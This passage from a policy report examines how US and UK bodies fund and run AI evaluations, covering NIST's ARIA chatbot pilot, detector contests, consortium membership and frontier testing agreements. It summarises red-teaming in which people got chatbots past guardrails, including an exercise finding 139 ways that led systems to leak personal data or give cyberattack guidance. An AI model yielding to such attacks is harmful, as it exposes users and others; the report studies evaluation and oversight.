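| NIST's AI work outside the centre, 2026 | About $45 million | General evaluations, guidelines and standards | Mainly performance, interoperability and conformity | Federal Budget IQ |
| CAISI, 2026 | Up to $10 million | AI research, standards and testing | All five | Federal Budget IQ |
| NIST's AI work outside the centre, 2027 request | $46 million | As in 2026 | Mainly performance, interoperability and conformity | NIST |
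| The centre, 2027 request | $27 million | As in 2026, with more rapid tests and published evaluations | All five | NIST |
| The centre, House bill, 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year, authorised only | The centre's work under a new law | All five | Roll Call |
| NSA and nuclear weapons laboratories | Not public | Tests that need secret knowledge | Dangerous capability | None |
| UK AISI, 2025/26 | £66 million | Tests of frontier models, and research on making them safer | Mainly dangerous capability and propensity | DSIT |
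| UK AISI, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year | As in 2025/26 | Mainly dangerous capability and propensity | DSIT |
| UK AISI, announced October 2026 | £120 million, years unknown | Expansion of the institute | Mainly dangerous capability and propensity | Hürriyet Daily News |
| UK National Measurement System, 2025/26 to 2029/30 | £130 million to £145 million a year | Measurement of all kinds, mostly unrelated to AI | Not divided by test | DSIT |

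### Counting the mixed programmes

In the United States, the share of NIST's AI money that goes to measuring danger depends mostly on how one counts the centre's work. If all of that work concerns dangerous capabilities and propensities, the share was 18 percent in 2026 and would be 37 percent under the 2027 request. If only half of it does, the shares fall to 9 and 18 percent. Neither Congress nor NIST reserved money for measuring danger alone in either year, so the share is zero if one counts only money set aside in that way.

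People who think commercial measurement prepares for risk testing would also count some of the general work. If a fifth of that work produces statistics and software that risk testers can use, and the whole centre counts as well, the share rises to about 35 percent in 2026 and 50 percent in the request. The fifth is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real proportion. General measurement still got most of NIST's AI money in 2026 by each of these counts.

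Excluding the National Measurement System, nearly all the British money in the table goes to UK AISI, which studies dangerous capabilities and propensities. Including it reduces UK AISI's share in 2025/26 to 34 percent. Leaving it out is fairer, because most of that system has nothing to do with AI and the American figures likewise omit NIST's general metrology. Adding NIST's $332 million for core metrology and measurement services would reduce the American centre's share to below 3 percent. Britain therefore puts a much larger part of its budget into frontier risks, whether or not general metrology is counted.

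The UK AI Security Institute spends some of its budget on work other than measurement. It also looks for ways to make AI systems safer, and has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers.

### Spending outside the published budgets

The largest gap in the American figures is spending by the security agencies. The US government does not publish the NSA's budget, so outsiders cannot tell what the classified cyber tests cost. The nuclear weapons laboratories publish more, but a scientist who spends a week testing a model may charge the time to a programme with another name. The salaries of other agencies' experts on the TRAINS taskforce may not appear in the centre's budget.

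This hidden spending could change the answer for the government as a whole. In 2026, NIST had about $45 million for general AI measurement and $10 million for the centre. If the security agencies spent another $35 million on testing AI for dangers, a small sum for agencies of their size, spending on the two purposes would be equal, assuming all the centre's work counts as danger testing. Some commercial testing is also hard to see, such as the GSA's work on choosing AI products for federal agencies. The published figures can therefore show NIST's priorities, but not those of the whole US government.

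Britain's figures also leave out UK AISI's priority access to public computers that cost more than £1.5 billion. A tester without such access would have to rent computing power from its own budget, so UK AISI's £66 million may go further than the same amount would at CAISI.

### How many people do the work

NIST's whole AI programme had the equivalent of 82 full-time employees of all kinds in 2026. NIST does not report the centre's staff separately. UK AISI, which works on frontier AI, reports more than 100 technical staff alone. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 for each technical employee, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing.

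The 2027 request would add 34 positions, all at the centre. NIST expected these to amount to 25 full-time employees in the first year, because hiring takes time. The positions include five AI research scientists, five AI evaluation scientists, two specialists in offensive hacking and one "AI standards architect". This suggests that the centre wants to expand its testing much more than its standards work, though the evaluation scientists could test models on either programming or hacking.

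Staff pay and benefits account for about a third of the proposed increase, and research contracts and services from outside the government would take roughly another third. Contractors might therefore do much of the new work. Apart from three administrative jobs, the new positions pay about $144,000 or $169,000 a year, which may not overcome the recruiting problem Kratsios described to the House. The centre has also had trouble keeping directors. One lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months.

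None of the 34 job titles mentions biology, although one of the two "physical scientist" jobs might go to a chemist. The centre could get help from its existing staff, contractors or other agencies. NIST's biotechnology programme has about 140 people, but they mainly help companies develop and manufacture products, and the White House wanted to cut the programme's budget by 35 percent.

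## What NIST's evaluations of generative AI test

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) publishes the designs of its evaluations, sometimes including the questions it asked a chatbot about the sitcom *Friends*. These designs describe AI tests outside NIST's frontier-model centre that its budget does not itemise. Three ITL programmes cover the newer kinds of AI. ARIA observes people using chatbots, NIST GenAI runs contests between systems that produce text and systems that try to detect it, and AITE scores models on data their developers have not seen.

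### Spoilers, hamburgers and a trip to Baltimore

ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) is the programme most concerned with harm. NIST launched it in 2024 and said the programme would support the US AI Safety Institute, according to Industrial Cyber's *NIST launches ARIA program to assess societal impacts, ensure trustworthy AI systems*. In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) argued that accuracy is a poor guide to harm, because a system can perform its task very well and still contribute to bad outcomes. They wanted evidence of what happens when people use the system.

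The pilot, ARIA 0.1, was small. Five organisations submitted seven applications, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) reported in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Each was a chatbot built for one or more of three scenarios:

- In TV Spoilers, the chatbot discusses a series without revealing anything after a chosen episode.
- In Meal Planner, it suggests food that suits someone's diet, allergies and preferences.
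- In Pathfinder, it plans a trip without inventing places or routes.

NIST tested the applications at three levels. The first, model testing, used a short script of prompts, which are printed in the full report (NIST, 2025). One set includes a request for the plot of *Friends* with no spoilers beyond season 4, episode 22, followed by two questions about Chandler's and Monica's love interests. The cutoff falls just before the two become a couple. Another set contains requests for Fourth of July hamburgers for a vegetarian, for someone with a nut allergy and for eight people on a budget. At the second level, red teaming, people tried to make the chatbot break its rules. At the third, field testing, people used it for their own purposes, such as finding out about a show they might watch. NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework later recommended this kind of mixture.

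Seven trained annotators then judged 508 dialogues. They recorded a guardrail violation if the chatbot released prohibited information or withheld information it should have given. At first they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, could not tell 111 times, and skipped the question 223 times because of an earlier answer. NIST also lists judgments made after calibration, the stage at which annotators discuss difficult cases and try to settle their disagreements. These include 49 violations and 218 negatives. Violations made up 29 percent of the definite answers before calibration and 18 percent after it. The two sets may not cover the same dialogues, so some of the drop could come from which cases the annotators reviewed.

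These totals combine all three scenarios and both kinds of violation. Refusing to name an actor's other shows counts the same as giving away the ending. That makes sense for a product, since customers dislike both, but someone worried about dangerous information cares much more about leaks. NIST planned to release anonymised dialogues, which would let outsiders count the two separately, but in June 2026 the resources listed on its *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* page did not include them.

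### How NIST calculated a risk score of 4.29

NIST combines the annotators' judgments and the testers' questionnaires into the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx, which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. The original design had four dimensions, including safety and fairness, but the pilot scored only validity and reliability, which roughly means whether an application consistently does what its users need.

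Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain the method. They arrange the scores in a tree, with individual answers at the bottom and the overall score at the top, so that a reader can trace where a number came from. These are the upper parts of the tree for an application in the TV Spoilers scenario:

| Testing level | Annotators' score | Testers' own ratings | Average of the two |
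|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 2.29 | None | 2.29 |
| Red teaming | 3.75 | 3.34 | 3.55 |
| Field testing | 3.58 | 5.00 | 4.29 |

The overall score, 4.29, is the highest figure in the last column. This is a cautious choice, because a good result at one level cannot offset a bad one at another. But almost every figure below the overall score is an average. The red-teaming annotators' 3.75, for instance, is the mean of nine items, including guardrail violations (5.40), unnatural dialogue (5.00) and low-value information (4.69).

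The exception is the field testers' 5.00, which is the median, or middle value, of the application's scores on five questions. The application scored 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, 1.67 for being inaccurate, and 0.0 for revealing spoilers, which means that the typical tester strongly disagreed that it had revealed any. The median is unaffected by how low that last score is. With a mean, the testers' ratings would have been 3.33 and the field testing score 3.46, so the overall score would have been 3.55, from red teaming.

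So the overall risk score of a chatbot meant to keep secrets depended on ratings from users who found it only moderately helpful. A 5.00 corresponds to the midpoint of the seven-point scale they used. The pilot had only 19 field testers in all, so a few people's opinions could have moved the score. The annotators did find violations in the field tests, which they scored 3.26. They may have noticed spoilers that users missed, or counted information that the chatbot wrongly withheld.

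If the annotators had scored guardrail violations in red teaming at the maximum of 10 instead of 5.40, and nothing else had changed, the overall score would still have been 4.29. The red-teaming score would have risen from 3.55 to 3.80, still below the field-testing score. Red teamers would probably have reported more successful attacks as well, and if that item had also gone to 10, the overall score would have been about 5.5. Greenberg and colleagues describe both 4.29 and the meal planner's 6.30 as signs of moderate risk, so an application whose guardrails failed under every attack could still be described as moderate risk.

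Scores on some items may not depend on the application being tested. In field testing, three applications doing different jobs scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for low-value information. It would be surprising if the three were really so alike. Two annotators supplied all 65 annotations in the category that includes this item.

The pilot scores have no error bars, and Greenberg and colleagues warn against using them to rank models. They present the tree as a way to find problems, which it does fairly well. The meal planner, for example, scored 6.30 in a few scripted tests but only 2.80 in field testing, a difference that a single published score would have hidden. They suggest that users might have missed faults, the model might struggle with scripted prompts, or the script might be a poor imitation of real use.

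NIST weighted every item equally in the pilot but intends to explore other weightings. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, agencies and industries will be able to adjust future scores to the risks they are willing to take. A security agency could then give most of the weight to leaks, but it would still need a scenario in which a leak matters.

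### Can a TV spoiler stand in for a weapon?

NIST meant each scenario to represent something more serious. Meal planning stands in for AI that serves some groups of people worse than others, and travel planning for AI that states falsehoods confidently. In Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, TV spoilers represent easier access to information about things such as dangerous biological materials. The instructions for red teamers described the spoilers more broadly, as a stand-in for private, proprietary and "dangerous information".

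Using a substitute is sensible because NIST cannot give volunteers real weapons secrets and ask them to get a chatbot to reveal them. Schwartz and colleagues therefore proposed removing the sensitive content, or the "what", and keeping the ways in which people try to get it, or the "how". NIST also uses substitutes in other fields. Since 1996 it has tested speaker recognition on recordings of telephone conversations, without recreating the conditions of a bank or call centre, and it credits these tests with advances in uses such as telephone banking.

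But a recorded telephone call is quite close to a call to a bank. A television plot is much further from a biological weapon. For the spoiler test to predict whether a model would leak weapons knowledge, at least four things would have to be true:

1. The same safeguards would have to protect both kinds of information. ARIA let teams add their spoiler guardrails in the software that connected their application to NIST, or on their own systems. Developers usually protect weapons knowledge by training the model to refuse and by adding filters for that subject. A team could build an excellent spoiler guardrail on top of a model whose weapons safeguards are poor, or the reverse.
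2. The model would have to know the dangerous material about as well as it knows television. Almost any large language model knows how *Friends* ends. Whether it can guide a novice through growing a virus is often the very thing a tester wants to find out.
3. The two secrets would have to be similar in form. One sentence can spoil an ending, whereas making a weapon takes many correct steps. An attacker can ask about each step separately, and each question may look like ordinary coursework. There is also no equivalent of episode 22 in biology, after which everything is off limits.
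4. Attackers would have to be about as persistent as red teamers. ARIA's 51 red teamers worked from brief instructions and had little to gain. A determined attacker could spend months on the problem and use software to try thousands of prompts.

The first two conditions are probably false for many models, and the third is false almost by definition. The two kinds of leak might still be correlated, perhaps because developers who take care to prevent one also take care to prevent the other. Researchers could check by testing the same models on spoilers and on weapons questions. With 20 models, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. With seven, the number of applications in the pilot, it would have to exceed about 0.75. A government laboratory could run the weapons tests in private and publish only the correlation.

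Schwartz and colleagues accepted that the stand-in scenarios needed testing, and wrote that each round of ARIA would establish how well they approximate the real risks. The pilot did not establish this, because it had no weapons scenario to compare with the spoilers scenario.

The spoiler test provides reasonable evidence about leaks of commercial secrets, but very little about weapons. A shop that tells its chatbot not to reveal next month's discounts relies on much the same sort of added instruction or filter as a spoiler guardrail. The secret is a simple fact that the chatbot certainly has, and a customer trying to get it may be no more determined than a red teamer.

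NIST has continued the ARIA programme, and its list of publications includes a planning manual, dated 18 September 2026, for ARIA-style evaluations. ARIA's purpose remains research, and in its *ARIA Program Overview* slides NIST rules out using it for "operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes".

### The red-teaming exercise of October 2024

ARIA also included an exercise that dealt directly with dangerous information, but NIST never published the findings. In October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company, organised a two-day exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, where about 40 researchers tried to get past the safeguards of several AI products. They found 139 new ways to do so, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which drew on reporting by WIRED. Some of these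 led systems to disclose personal data or give guidance on cyberattacks. The researchers also tested NIST's framework of generative AI risks and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to be useful.

This exercise comes closer to meeting the first condition in the list above, because the participants attacked safeguards on existing products, not guardrails added for a spoiler test. The count of 139 doesn't show how useful the answers would have been to a criminal, which would take an uplift study to measure. But other testers could have learned from the report which safeguards failed and which of NIST's categories needed work.

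The reasons for withholding the study are disputed. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST wanted to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. One participant suspected political resistance to work on diversity. Another theory was that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. If so, the decision is odd, since the methods of an exercise like this would also be useful for testing safeguards against weapons questions. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

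### Contests between writers and detectors

NIST GenAI is a more traditional programme, built on the common task method. Some teams enter generators, which produce content. Others enter detectors (NIST also calls them discriminators), which estimate whether a machine produced a given piece of content. Each side has a reason to improve when the other does.

*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent full report on results and covers a text pilot that began in April 2024. For the pilot, 172 organisations registered but only 14 took part, with six generator teams and eleven detector teams. The generator teams received 25 articles on a topic and had to summarise them. The detector teams then scored each summary from 0 (human) to 1 (AI) without knowing who had written it.

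NIST used two main measures. The first is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI summary a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The second is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the detector's scores and the truth, so lower is better.

A detector needs to do well on both AUC and Brier score. Suppose it gives every human essay a score of 0.90 and every AI essay 0.95. Its AUC is a perfect 1, but a teacher who treats any score above 0.5 as AI would accuse every student. Its Brier score for the human essays would be 0.81, where 0 is perfect, which reflects these errors. Iyer and colleagues report Brier scores for human and AI texts separately, so readers can see which kind of mistake a detector makes.

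In the first round, the best detector perfectly distinguished GPT-4's summaries from human ones, while a few others did worse than guessing. By the third round, the test contained 1,683 summaries, 180 of them written by people. Some generators fooled most detectors, though a few detectors recognized summaries from nearly every generator as machine-written. Detection generally improved from round to round, but the test sets changed and the number of outside detector teams fell from eleven to eight to six, so some of the improvement could have come from weaker teams dropping out.

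NIST counts an AUC of 0.5 or below as a success for the generator, which can be misleading. In one third-round pairing the AUC was 0.0083, so the detector gave the human summary the higher score more than 99 percent of the time. It separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order. Its developers could have corrected nearly all of these errors by reversing its scores for that generator, which would not help a detector with an AUC of 0.5.

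The pilot is useful to publishers and schools, and Iyer and colleagues also mention adversaries who might use AI text to deceive the public. But it tested only summaries written entirely by humans or entirely by AI, and much real writing now mixes the two. It also did not measure whether anyone would believe the text or act on it.

Other contests in the programme plainly test product performance. In a pilot on code, described on NIST's *GenAI* page, AI systems write unit tests, small programs that check whether another program works. These check elementary Python programs, such as a function that adds two whole numbers. NIST closed the second round in March 2026. *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Generators* (Awad, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar contest for images, in which detectors look for pictures made wholly by AI.

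The 2026 text challenge comes closer to measuring something harmful. It adds a third role, the prompter, who writes two sets of prompts for other teams' generators, one to produce accurate text and one to produce misleading text that the public will find credible. Detectors must then estimate what proportion of people would believe each text's main message. NIST's *GenAI* page says the purpose of collecting believable falsehoods is to train detectors to recognise them.

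Officials would learn something about mass deception from this, which they cannot learn from summaries of news articles. It also gives teams a reason to get better at deception, because a prompter succeeds when more people would believe the text. The worry about hacking contests applies here too, though persuasive writing already has so many buyers that one more contest probably makes little difference. In October 2026 NIST listed the text challenge as under way, along with one on watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify AI images. Contests on images and audio had not yet begun, and NIST had not set dates for the main phases of the text challenge.

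### AITE's hidden data

In July 2026, NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform that grades models on sequestered data. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes two kinds of participant. Data providers supply a dataset that nobody else can obtain, along with a task to perform on it, and learn how well leading models perform it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others.

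The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page. Doing well on the genomics task would not show that a model could help anyone make a pathogen. The public safety task concerns events in video, so its results might interest a police force or a transport operator.

AITE began with these three tests and results from a single model. NIST plans four phases:

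1. It accepts a very small number of further tests and models while it works out how to deal with outside partners.
2. It adds a few more and widens the range of subjects and kinds of data.
3. It takes on large numbers of both.
4. It keeps growing and adapts to new needs.

The plan has no dates, because the pace depends on NIST's capacity and how many people want to take part. NIST hopes to eventually have hundreds of tests. A public leaderboard will name each model and give its scores with a measure of uncertainty, which CoRIx lacks. In its FAQ on AITE, NIST sensibly warns that a model's results may not carry over to new data or tasks, at least while there are so few tests.

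The platform could hold more dangerous material, but AITE's design makes that unlikely. NIST promises to protect datasets as controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. That would rule out nuclear weapons designs, but perhaps not a set of hacking tasks. However, outside data providers propose the tasks, and NIST selects the early ones by how easy they are to add and how much impact they should have. Developers enter voluntarily and the results are public, so a company that would gladly compete at analysing video has little reason to enter a test that might rank its model first at helping someone break into a power grid.

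## Industry's part in the NIST consortium

Outside organisations also help NIST work out how to measure AI. Many do this through the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, which brings companies, universities, non-profits and public bodies together with the agency's researchers. Companies make up just over half of its members, so it is reasonable to ask whether they steer public measurement towards tests that suit their products.

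### From safety to adoption

NIST began recruiting members for the consortium in November 2023. In its Federal Register notice (2023), NIST said it expected much of the research to concern evaluations and ways of making AI systems safer and more trustworthy. It received more than 600 letters of interest, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*. The consortium started in February 2024 with over 200 members, and NIST called it "the largest collection of test and evaluation teams established to date".

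NIST (2024) listed five working groups, on risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. By December 2024 the consortium had more than 290 members. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes their first in-person meeting, held that month. Members presented work on evaluating whether models could help people misuse chemistry and biology, on safeguards against deliberate misuse, and on a template for companies to report how they manage risks.

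The consortium's aims changed under President Trump. WIRED reported that a revised agreement members received in early March 2025 no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of them. According to a copy of the story, *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*, NIST asked members in the agreement to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". NIST also rewrote the consortium's list of goals. One goal had been to favour research that gave a fuller understanding of AI's effects on society and the economy, but in the new version NIST favours research that will "promote the development and use of AI".

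NIST formally renamed the consortium on 29 May 2026 and invited new members. It said it would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote American AI. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August, which suggests that the members had been doing little. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had never made records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments public. This is slightly overstated, since NIST did publish a summary of the December 2024 meeting, but the summary contains no detailed findings and does not identify who argued for what.

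Six task groups have replaced the original five:

- **AI TEVV Zero Draft** helps prepare NIST's proposed text for a standard on testing.
- **AI Documentation Cards** writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- **Annotation for AI Risks and Validity** develops tools for ARIA, the programme in which annotators judged chatbots on TV spoilers and meal plans.
- **AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods** looks for gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation.
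- **Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)** works with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, on problems such as false information, leaks and faulty reasoning. The aim is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence.
- **Chemical and Biological Security** restarts a group from the old consortium, so that members can share ways of measuring AI relevant to those fields.

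Capability evaluations and red-teaming no longer have their own groups. The methods group could take up capability evaluations, and BENGAL could take up some of the red-teaming, since it also studies how vulnerable models are to attack. But only one of the six groups is clearly about a dangerous capability, and none is devoted to hacking or propensities. NIST's frontier-model centre still works on both, but NIST has mostly stopped organising the consortium around these subjects.

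### Who belongs

NIST's membership list of 20 October 2026 has 190 entries. Three universities appear twice, which leaves 187 organisations. The table sorts them by their main business and counts a company as a developer only if it builds general-purpose AI models.

| Kind of member | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | 12 | 6% |
| Other companies | 54 | 29% |
| Consultancies, law firms and sellers of AI testing or compliance services | 33 | 18% |
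| Trade, professional and standards bodies | 17 | 9% |
| Universities | 41 | 22% |
| Civil-society groups and non-profit research organisations | 28 | 15% |
| Public bodies | 2 | 1% |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Adobe, ElevenLabs, Salesforce and Scale AI are among the other companies, but all four do some work on models. Counting them as developers would raise the developers' share to 9 percent. The non-profits include the New York Public Library; RAND and MITRE, which both do a lot of work for the government; and the Partnership on AI, which has technology companies among its partners. One entry seems to merge the health insurer Kaiser with the accountancy firm KPMG. The line between consultancies and other companies is the least certain, because several small firms sell both software and advice.

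The three kinds of company add up to 99 members, or 53 percent, but their interests differ. A developer may prefer fewer tests, a firm that sells testing would gain from more, and a bank that buys AI wants to know whether it works. About a third of the organizations in the civil-society and research group, including METR and the Center for AI Safety, work mainly on severe risks from AI.

The number of members is also a poor measure of their influence. Microsoft owns another member, GitHub, and large developers can speak through trade associations as well as for themselves. Taking part costs money, which favours large organisations here as it does on standards committees. LF AI & Data, a foundation for open-source AI, reported that people from its communities had joined all five of the original working groups. Giving each of five groups one day of an engineer's time a week would take the equivalent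 of one full-time employee, or $350,000 a year at IFP's estimate.

The consortium has shrunk by more than a third since December 2024. Organisations on the inaugural list (NIST, 2024) that are no longer listed include the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a labour-movement body; the Electronic Privacy Information Center; and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Oracle and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI are on the new list but not the inaugural one, as are the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills. NIST does not explain the departures, but it required existing members to sign an amended agreement, and some may have refused or neglected to do so.

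### What members sign

Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, a type of contract that Congress created in 1986 to let federal laboratories work with outsiders. This agreement is separate from the ones under which developers let the frontier-model centre test their models.

NIST expects members to contribute technical expertise, in subjects from security flaws to economics, along with models, data or products. They may also provide computing infrastructure or host meetings. NIST contributes its own researchers and runs the projects. Under the law on CRADAs, a federal laboratory can provide staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay its partner, although the partner can pay the laboratory. NIST's invitation to join does not mention a fee. Public money therefore pays for NIST's work, and members pay their own staff.

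The same law sets the basic rules on ownership. A company usually keeps the rights to what its employees invent, and the government gets a free licence to use it. If the laboratory's employees invent something during the joint work, the company can get the option of an exclusive licence in an agreed field. These rules matter less for guidelines, because nobody can patent advice about testing. But the law also lets a laboratory withhold commercially sensitive results for up to five years. NIST gives its template agreement to qualifying applicants, so other people cannot easily check how it applies these rules to the consortium.

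The amended agreement restricts what members can say. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, gives members one approved statement about their membership and prohibits any others. They may share NIST's announcements, but must send NIST drafts of opinion articles for clearance. The approved statement makes clear that NIST does not endorse members' products, which should stop companies from presenting membership as an endorsement. The restriction also makes it hard for a university or non-profit to tell the public if companies overruled it.

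NIST has repeatedly promised that the consortium's work will be "open and transparent". But it shares the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, only with members.

### The capture argument

Regulatory capture happens when special interests steer government action to their own advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Companies can then present their own practices as "best practices", knowing that poorer competitors or those with different designs will struggle to follow them.

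The consortium does not regulate anyone, but its recommendations could still favor large developers. Suppose a large developer already runs 200 tests before each release and persuades a task group to recommend all of them. The developer has no extra work to do, while a start-up must build the tests or explain to customers why it has not. The large developer may also prefer to leave out a test for a capability it does not want examined. All this can happen without anyone bribing or pressuring an official, as long as most of the task group's members know the 200 tests well.

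NIST's admission rules do little to prevent it. The agency screens applicants and requires them to have something technical to offer, but it selects them on a first-come, first-served basis and sets no quota for any sector.

Evidence from other fields suggests that business has an advantage in Washington. Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites, found that US agencies tended to change draft rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. Those rules were binding, though, and companies have less reason to fight over voluntary guidelines.

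### The case for having industry in the room

Supporters of the consortium reply that NIST cannot do the work without industry, which has the models and most of the engineers who understand them. Many of the problems are also "pre-competitive", as Taylor put it in a slide presentation, *US AI Safety Institute Consortium*, meaning that rivals all need to solve them and none would gain much by solving them alone. His examples included Genome in a Bottle, a NIST consortium that produces well-studied human DNA so that laboratories can check their sequencing machines.

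Access to models is a weaker reason to involve companies than it looks. Only 12 members develop general-purpose models, and NIST already gets access to the most important ones through separate agreements. It could also accept a company's model without asking the company what to test. Engineers' expertise is a better reason, because people who build and deploy these systems know of failures that outsiders may take months to discover. But NIST can also draw on such knowledge from members like METR and Apollo Research, which are known for evaluating frontier models that other organisations built.

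The consortium's history counts against the capture argument. By the same coding rule, companies were also a little over half of the inaugural members in February 2024, when the consortium had groups for capability evaluations and red-teaming. Industry's share hardly changed, but the consortium's aims changed a great deal after a new president took office. NIST attributes the new direction to Trump's executive order of January 2025 and the AI Action Plan. Companies may have influenced the White House, but they could have done so without joining the consortium.

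### Whose comments changed a draft

To judge how much industry influenced a NIST document, it would help to know who asked for each change and whether NIST made it. Membership lists don't show this, but some of the information is available for NIST AI 800-1, guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. The US AI Safety Institute published a first draft in July 2024, received comments from more than 70 experts, and published a second draft in January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes.

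Two of the main changes match what industry wanted. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade association in the consortium, complained that the first draft was addressed only to developers. It asked for guidance for everyone involved in supplying and using a model, particularly when the model is open. NIST added material for other companies in the supply chain and adapted the guidelines for developers of open models. SIIA also wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where nobody yet had the technical guidance to carry them out, but the main changes do not include such a label.

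But groups outside industry also asked for some of the same things or welcomed them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank outside the consortium, called for guidelines suited to both open and closed models in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The Center for AI Policy, a safety group also outside the consortium, praised the new supply-chain guidance in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) and was pleased that several other changes matched its earlier advice.

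NIST also added long appendices on chemical and biological misuse, hacking, and ways to measure misuse risk. So in the clearest example available, a draft became more detailed about dangerous capabilities after industry commented on it. This counts against the idea that companies routinely weaken such work, but it is only one document, and NIST wrote it under the previous administration. A change that matches a request also does not prove influence, since NIST's staff may have planned it anyway.

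Requests on which commenters disagreed would be more revealing. Suppose companies make 40 requests and NIST accepts 20, while civil-society groups make 10 and NIST accepts 5. Both succeed half the time, and companies get more changes only because they ask for more. If the two sides directly disagreed on 8 of those requests and NIST sided with companies on 7, capture would be a much better explanation.

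Researchers can attempt this kind of count when NIST publishes the comments it receives. For example, NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists submissions by name, including those from Amazon Web Services and the American Civil Liberties Union. To do the same for the consortium's task groups, researchers would need to know who proposed each test, which proposals NIST dropped, and why. NIST could publish this information without revealing any test questions.

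## Frontier model testing for US national security

NIST tests frontier models for danger mainly outside the consortium, under separate agreements with the companies that build them. By May 2026 its frontier-model centre, then named CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST has not said how many tested for dangers and how many measured ordinary performance, but the agreements, the centre's partners and its published reports give a fair idea of what it tests.

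### Agreements with five developers

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get major new models before and after their release. It would work with the companies on ways to assess capabilities and "safety risks" and to reduce those risks. It also planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

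CAISI has since partly filled the first gap. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement does not use the word "safety", and the agreements' aims now include voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding within government of AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition".

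The access seems well suited to looking for dangers. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified environments. But the government has not disclosed the agreements' terms, as *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted that month, so outsiders cannot tell how long testers get or whether developers must respond to their findings.

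The other agencies give their advice through TRAINS, a taskforce formed in November 2024 that CAISI chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its scope as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more". Ten of the Department of Energy's national laboratories joined at the start, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). Members help develop tests, assess risks together and try to break models' safeguards.

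By May 2026 TRAINS was 17 months old, had worked under two presidents, and included people from more than ten agencies. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* therefore overstated the change when it described the taskforce as new and the testing as "a sharp reversal" of the White House's hands-off policy.

### What CAISI measured in DeepSeek's models

Most public information about CAISI's methods comes from its reports on Chinese models, which the Action Plan directed it to publish. The first, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The table groups the main findings from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* by subject.

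| Kind of measure | What CAISI measured and how | Result |
|---|---|---|
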